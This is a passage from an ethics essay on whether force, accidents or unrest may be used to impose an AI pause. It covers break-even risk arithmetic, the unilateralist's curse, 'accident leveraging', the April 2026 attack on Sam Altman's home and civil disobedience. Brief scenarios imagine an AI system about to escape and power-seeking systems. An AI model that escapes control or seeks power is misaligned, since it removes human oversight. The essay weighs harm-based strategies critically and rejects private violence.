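Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence. If the fraction in square brackets is less than one, waiting does more harm than good. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years for a starting risk of 50 per cent, eight months for 20 per cent, and zero for 10 per cent.

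Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good once developers have a very capable system but have not yet deployed it widely, because they can then test the system itself. In his models, the best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years. He advises moving quickly until that stage, which is almost the opposite of MIRI's plan.

The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, whereas an AI developer would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, since those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from faster development than those who are young and comfortable. He also grants that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and he includes some risk aversion in his later models. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is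 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs those dangers against the risk of deploying AI too early, and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept bigger risks, so better safety techniques might encourage some of them to deploy sooner.

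### How much safety a pause buys

A pause can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its announced length. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, while its other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

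Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

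Extra time reduces the risk only if researchers use it well. If the risk is 10 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, lowering it by 0.6 percentage points would take about seven months of real delay. If safety work removed only a hundredth each year, it would take about six years. Even at the faster rate, a delay of two or three days would lower the risk by less than 0.01 points. Anthropic's decision can still be sensible, because a company that postpones its own training run does not risk starting a war.

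Amodei has argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger from AI. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and will therefore probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a short enforced pause might create most of the danger of war that a longer one would, but provide little of the safety.

A badly designed pause could increase the risk from AI. Bostrom points out that an exemption for national security could move research into secret military projects. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless, leaving people less willing to accept another when it was needed. In either case Δp could be negative, and then force would not be a good way to impose the pause, however low the risk of war.

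### Racing and sabotage both raise the risk of war

A world without enforcement could also end in nuclear war, so Δq has to measure the difference between the two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine what would happen if states raced to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They describe three ways in which AI could undermine nuclear deterrence:

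- Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces or their command systems.
- AI could help locate an enemy's submarines and missiles, which would make a first strike more tempting.
- Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to notice a false alarm.

A race would make these dangers worse by leaving governments less time to negotiate limits and calm a crisis.

Threatening to sabotage rival projects, as under MAIM, could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to become better at resisting hackers, which could leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training its best model there. They conclude that racing and sabotage-based deterrence both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but say they cannot determine which raises it more. They prefer international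 cooperation to either.

They are also unsure whether deterrence would make AI itself safer. Deterrence would give researchers more time, but it could also lead states to train systems to overpower their rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the dangers of four courses with more confidence.

| Course | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war |
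|---|---|---|
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low |
| American national project to build advanced AI first | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | High |

Two MIRI researchers who favour a halt made these judgements. Their low rating for war applies to a halt that the main powers have agreed to, so it is weak evidence about the danger of bombing a country that has refused to join.

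### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which does not require proof of danger, counts against bombing a nuclear power as well as against building superintelligence, so it does not replace this arithmetic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, and that people overlook this because they focus on only one danger.

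The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that the precautionary principle should apply only under certain conditions, taken from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond the minimum they can secure, and the options they reject must have unacceptable possible outcomes. They should then choose the option whose worst realistic outcome is least bad. This rule does not clearly favour enforcing a pause by force, because a strike could start a nuclear war and still fail to prevent superintelligence. The second condition is also open to dispute, because a patient who needs a new treatment would care about the further gains from AI.

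The philosopher Daniel Steel suggested in 2014 that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. A rule against anything that could plausibly kill billions would then support licensing and chip inspections, but not missile strikes on a nuclear power. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel would choose the least burdensome. The test helps little if only force would work, because acting and not acting could then both kill billions, and the government would still have to compare the probabilities.

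### The unilateralist's curse

When several governments can each take a step that affects everyone, the one that acts may be the one that has made the biggest mistake, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

Suppose a strike would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each state estimates that value with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A state attacks if its estimate is above zero, so it has to overestimate the value by more than 1. Any one state has about a 16 per cent chance of doing so.

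| States able to act alone | Chance that at least one attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 9, the number of nuclear powers | 79% |

If the strike needed a majority of the nine, the chance of this mistake would be below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the states' errors are independent. Allies who share faulty intelligence would be more likely to make the same error, so a vote among them would protect people less.

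The curse applies equally to AI developers. If nine companies can each release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Vetoes cause the opposite problem. If a strike were justified, and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one vetoed it.

Article XII lets each state act on its own estimate, which creates a risk of the unilateralist's curse. Requiring a majority vote before any attack would reduce that risk without giving one government a veto. When there is no time for a vote, a state should at least ask why others with similar information have not acted. Kennedy's officials could have asked this in 1963, when the Soviet Union showed no interest in joint action against China's nuclear weapons program.

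### How strong must the evidence be?

Suppose that destroying a real superintelligence project would cut AI risk by 4 points, but the government is unsure whether a suspicious site houses one. With the illustrative war risk, the expected cut in AI risk from a strike would equal the added risk of war if there were just a 15 per cent chance that the site houses a project. Few people would think a 15 per cent chance justifies bombing a town.

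A lesser-evil justification sets a higher standard, because a strike must save many more people than it kills. If the required ratio were five to one, the government would need to be about 76 per cent confident about the site. At seven to one, even certainty would not be enough. A government should choose its ratio before a crisis, when it is less tempted to pick one that permits the attack it wants.

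The government also has to be right about several things at once. If it is 80 per cent sure that the site holds the project, 80 per cent sure that the project is dangerous and 80 per cent sure that a strike would stop it, and these judgements are independent, there is only a 51 per cent chance that all three are correct.

The same probability can rest on different evidence. One government might put the danger from an AI project at 10 per cent after months of inspections, while another reaches the same figure from a single intelligence report. The second has more reason to wait, because a week of inspections could change its estimate. Waiting is a mistake only if the project might soon become impossible to stop.

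Safety tests of AI systems also have limits, and passing one should not reassure a developer much. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 20 per cent risk would pass 80 per cent of the time. Bostrom still finds that deciding whether to launch or wait based on repeated tests works better than fixing a launch date in advance. A treaty could similarly tie each step of enforcement to specific findings, such as hidden chips or an unauthorised training run.

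### Does extinction deserve extra weight?

The break-even condition counts only people alive today. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation, and humanity might last for millions of years more.

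Counting future people greatly lowers the break-even point. At about 130 million births a year, another thousand years would add 130 billion lives. If extinction would prevent all of them and the illustrative war would prevent none, the break-even point falls from 0.6 percentage points to less than 0.04. Delay also matters much less. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes humanity more likely to survive. His 2026 paper mostly recommends short delays because it considers only people who already exist.

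Many philosophers deny that failing to create happy people is as bad as killing people who are alive. A child killed in a war loses her own life, whereas someone who will never exist has no complaint. For this reason, contractualists in particular struggle to give extinction extra weight. On a more moderate view, extinction is worse than the deaths alone because it would also end projects that living people care about, such as science, art and raising families.

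Those who do count future people must count them when weighing the risks of enforcement as well as the risks of AI. A nuclear war might leave too few survivors for humanity to recover. If there were a one in ten chance that the illustrative war eventually led to extinction, break-even would rise again to about 0.13 points. An enforcement system could also lead to a lasting dictatorship or a permanent ban on useful technology, either of which future generations would have to live with.

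Giving extinction extra weight makes a peaceful pause easier to justify, because the pause's main drawback is delay. Using the same argument to justify force is more dangerous. With a break-even point of 0.04 percentage points, a government could defend risking billions of deaths by claiming to have cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 2,500. Expert estimates of that chance differ so widely that nobody could show such a small reduction was real.

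## May private advocates endanger others to bring about a pause?

The leaders who bombed Osirak and the officials who closed schools acted for a state. Campaigners for an AI pause hold no public office, but they can still endanger people. They can urge governments to use force, let an AI accident happen because it would win support for a ban, or attack developers.

### Arguing for state force

In 2023 Yudkowsky called for states to be ready to bomb data centres that broke a ban, which only a government could do. If a government followed his advice, its leaders would make their own decision and bear most of the responsibility for it. If that responsibility fell on the advocate instead, anyone who argued for a higher speed limit would be to blame for every extra death, and people could hardly debate risky policies.

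A speaker still bears some responsibility. If Kennedy had believed Curtis LeMay's assurance that the Soviet Union would not respond to an attack on Cuba, LeMay would have shared the blame for the war that followed. Campaigners have much less influence than generals, but they should still be honest about what could go wrong and precise about what they propose. Yudkowsky had to correct an interview remark in which he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons. He apologised and wrote that conventional weapons would be enough. A reader quoted this retraction in a comment on his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

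A listener might also act alone. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. American law similarly protects a call for violence unless the speaker intends to cause immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A magazine article addressed to governments is well within these limits.

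*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports the argument of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows anti-AI groups, that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise anxious young people even without a call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. If warning of extinction made someone responsible for violence, the heads of AI companies would be responsible too. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People need to hear such warnings if they are true. Those who give them should avoid claiming more certainty than they have and make clear that they oppose private attacks.

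### Letting accidents happen

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have suggested that preventing small AI accidents could make extinction more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred set out the reasoning in *Automation and Its Discontents*. Humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive, but people are unlikely to support one until they have seen AI do serious harm. Safety work that prevents accidents also removes these warnings. It might therefore be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban, a strategy known as accident leveraging.

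If expected deaths alone could justify risking an accident to bring about a pause, they could also justify causing one on purpose. Suppose that a pause would cut the risk of everyone dying from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, and that one accident would make the pause one percentage point more likely. Leaving aside the dangers of enforcement, the accident would save about 3.3 million lives on average, so it could kill thousands of people and still seem worthwhile.

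Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone may greatly raise the chance of serious harm to build support for a ban that might never come and might not be needed. The doctrine of double effect supports their view. Deliberately letting people come to harm is in this respect harder to justify than an airstrike on AI chips, because advocates would be relying on alarm at the victims' suffering to produce the ban, whereas a cleaner killed in the airstrike dies as a side effect.

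They also doubt the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so there might be no warning.

In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues write that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They want to put more effort into using accidents to bring about policy after they happen. They accept that this may make accidents more likely, but deny that it amounts to allowing them in the morally relevant sense. People typically allow an accident in that sense when they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help.

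This distinction works well in many cases. A campaigner who stops inspecting homes for fire risks in order to lobby for a sprinkler law does not wrong a family whose house later burns down, but an engineer who finds a fault in a hospital's AI system and keeps quiet wrongs the patients. The distinction is less helpful for judging a safety researcher who resigns because she hopes more accidents will follow. She may not know of any accident she could have prevented, but she still wants people to be hurt. Campaigners can avoid this problem by doing what they can to prevent accidents and drafting laws in advance for when one happens anyway. They can also point to near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

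### Using unrest over automation

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses might unite behind a global ban. Companies could not dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. Gradual change would be less useful, because governments could calm people with small concessions and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might at first back faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

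They admit this is ethically dubious but think it better than accident leveraging, which they consider closer to terrorism. Society normally lets firms that give proper notice replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

That defence does not apply to their strategy. A firm automates to cut costs and gains nothing from its former workers' misery, whereas a campaigner who opposes helping those workers in order to make them angrier is using their hardship as a tool. If the campaign succeeded in freezing AI, people would also lose many of the long-run benefits that are supposed to make the harm acceptable.

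Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment might also lead more skilled people to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power and make nuclear war more likely. The plan might depend on secrecy, since some campaigners would speed up automation while others organised the workers it hurt. If so, those workers would have no chance to object to the plan.

Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of unrest over automation leading to a permanent ban. The Luddites, English textile workers who attacked machinery in the nineteenth century, failed to stop automation. The closest case they offer is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that angry American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and that AI becomes harder to give up as an economy comes to depend on it. Sterri and Skjelbred expect labour movements to cooperate across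 borders, but a country that refused to join a ban could gain a large economic lead.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate, and security staff put the fire out, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Less than an hour later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Nobody was hurt.

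In a published essay called "A Eulogy for Man", Moreno-Gama had complained that "a few insecure men at the top" had chosen to risk everyone's extinction. He praised "the Warrior", who is willing to kill for his ideas, and asked readers to think of people who could not defend themselves. Police also found a document on him titled "Your Last Warning". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes it as a call to kill the heads of AI companies and their investors, with a list of names and addresses. In a passage quoted in the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the writer says that if he is going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example".

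The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson. Prosecutors say that the defendant tried to kill both Altman and a security guard, and that the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Separate federal charges carry up to 20 years for explosives and up to 10 for an unregistered firearm. Newsday (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

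His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. The district attorney, quoted in Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that the defendant "understood what he believed his mission to be". On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet ruled on his guilt.

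PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public forum, and a moderator had warned him about one in which he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI, a smaller group whose founders had left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protest, also condemned the attack. Stop AI said Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

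### Would imminent extinction justify private violence?

Critics sometimes say that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. *You can't trust violence*, an essay a campaigner wrote just after the attack, dismisses this as a taunt, but it reflects a serious argument. Anyone may use force to stop a murderer if the police will not come. If developers are about to kill everyone, they may be liable to defensive harm even if they mean well. If governments do nothing, a private person could claim the right to stop the developers.

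Some philosophers accept part of this argument. Jason Brennan argued in his 2018 book *When All Else Fails* that people may defend themselves and others against government officials under the same conditions as against anyone else. Company executives could hardly claim more protection than officials. But under those conditions, the force must still be necessary.

**Legitimate authority.** Thomas Aquinas held that only a ruler may start a war, and many later writers on just war have agreed. Locke explained that private self-defence is an exception because a victim facing a robber with a knife has no time to appeal to a judge, but that anyone who has time must go to the law. His exception therefore does not cover a person who plans an attack and travels from Texas to California to carry it out.

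In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying known rules, from private violence, which is chaotic. One reader objected that force can be predictable without being the state's, since Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king had broken. The philosopher Cécile Fabre goes further, arguing that individuals can in principle wage a just war without a state's authority if they meet the other conditions for a just war. Yudkowsky's distinction also counts against parts of Article XII, because the article enforces limits that can change suddenly, including on states that never accepted them.

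AI developers have no public authority to risk everyone's lives either. A company that builds superintelligence because it thinks a rival would do so less safely is also acting on its own judgement that there is an emergency.

**Likelihood of success.** If Altman had died, OpenAI would have replaced him and its rivals would have carried on. A private attacker who targeted the company's computers instead would be much weaker than an air force, and even air strikes have mostly just delayed nuclear programmes.

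**Effects on the cause.** *You can't trust violence* predicts that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that companies would shut out anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, and that cautious researchers would leave the field.

The evidence for a backlash is weaker than campaigners often suggest. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53 per cent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. But those campaigns sought independence or a change of regime, not a new technology policy. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay cites a 2021 review of experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of nonviolent protest made participants somewhat more favourable to the cause, by 0.25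 standard deviations. Reports of violent protest had an effect of −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. These experiments cannot show how a government would respond to a murder, but they give no reason to think violence would help.

**Necessity.** Peaceful campaigning was still possible. At the time of the attack, PauseAI's American branch was preparing a demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, and by the end of the year the head of Anthropic was asking for binding legislation. Campaigning might still fail, but that would not make murder necessary unless murder was likely to succeed.

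People can be wrong about whether violence will prevent mass death. In 1994 Paul Hill shot dead a Florida doctor who performed abortions, along with the doctor's escort, and said he was defending unborn children. A rule that lets people kill whenever they sincerely believe they are preventing mass death would have permitted these killings, and it would permit attacks by people who are deluded. The more people who judge for themselves, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly decide to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If a million people thought extinction was near and one in 100,000 of them wrongly concluded that violence would help, there would be ten attackers.

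If, however, the danger is real and the developers are liable to defensive harm, Altman might have no complaint on his own behalf about being attacked. But the attack would still be very unlikely to stop AI, so it would be neither necessary nor effective. It would also endanger people who are not liable, including the husband and small child who live with Altman and the guard whose job is to protect the house. The objection about authority would also remain while courts and legislatures could still act.

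These objections would be much weaker in the unusual case where an employee learns that a system is about to escape and can stop it only by cutting the power to an empty server room. She would be right to do so without asking permission. Unlike someone who attacks an executive at home, she would be stopping a specific and immediate danger, with a good chance of success and little risk to anyone.

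Some readers find it disturbing to argue about whether murder would work. One commenter on nablatheta's *Terrorism is bad actually* says that the moral objection is the only real one, and another points out that people later call successful terrorists liberators. When people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it worked, he denied having said that it would be and linked to his essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". The essay argues that people deceive themselves so easily about the greater good that they should follow firm rules against harming others, even when breaking one seems justified.

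### Civil and uncivil disobedience

Campaigners can break the law without endangering anyone else. John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and respect the law in general. The risk falls mainly on the campaigners themselves, who have chosen to take it.

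Some of Stop AI's actions come close to this model. One of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI. He also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, which was legal but endangered his own health. PauseAI rejects all illegal protest, and Stop AI's history gives it some reason for caution. Stop AI's other founder reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and in November 2025 callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI had removed both founders by the end of the year.

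The philosopher Candice Delmas argues that Rawls's model is too narrow. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which may be secret, evasive, offensive or even violent. She thinks the duties people often cite as reasons to obey the law, such as fairness and helping those in danger, can require them to break it when it is unjust. Her examples include helping migrants in secret and leaking government documents. But she expects resisters to respect other people's basic interests, including their lives and safety.

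Her view would support an AI company employee who anonymously leaked evidence that managers had hidden a test result showing a model was dangerous, because the leak would inform the public of a risk to their lives without putting anyone in physical danger. Her view would not support leaking the model itself, which could give many more people access to a dangerous system.

Sabotage of property is harder to judge. *You can't trust violence* counts it as violence because it can escalate and because fires are hard to control. Radical environmentalists who hammered spikes into trees to stop loggers ended up injuring people. Cutting the power to a data centre could likewise shut down a hospital's computers, which would put patients at risk without their consent. An activist who chains herself to the data centre's gate risks prison but doesn't endanger the patients.
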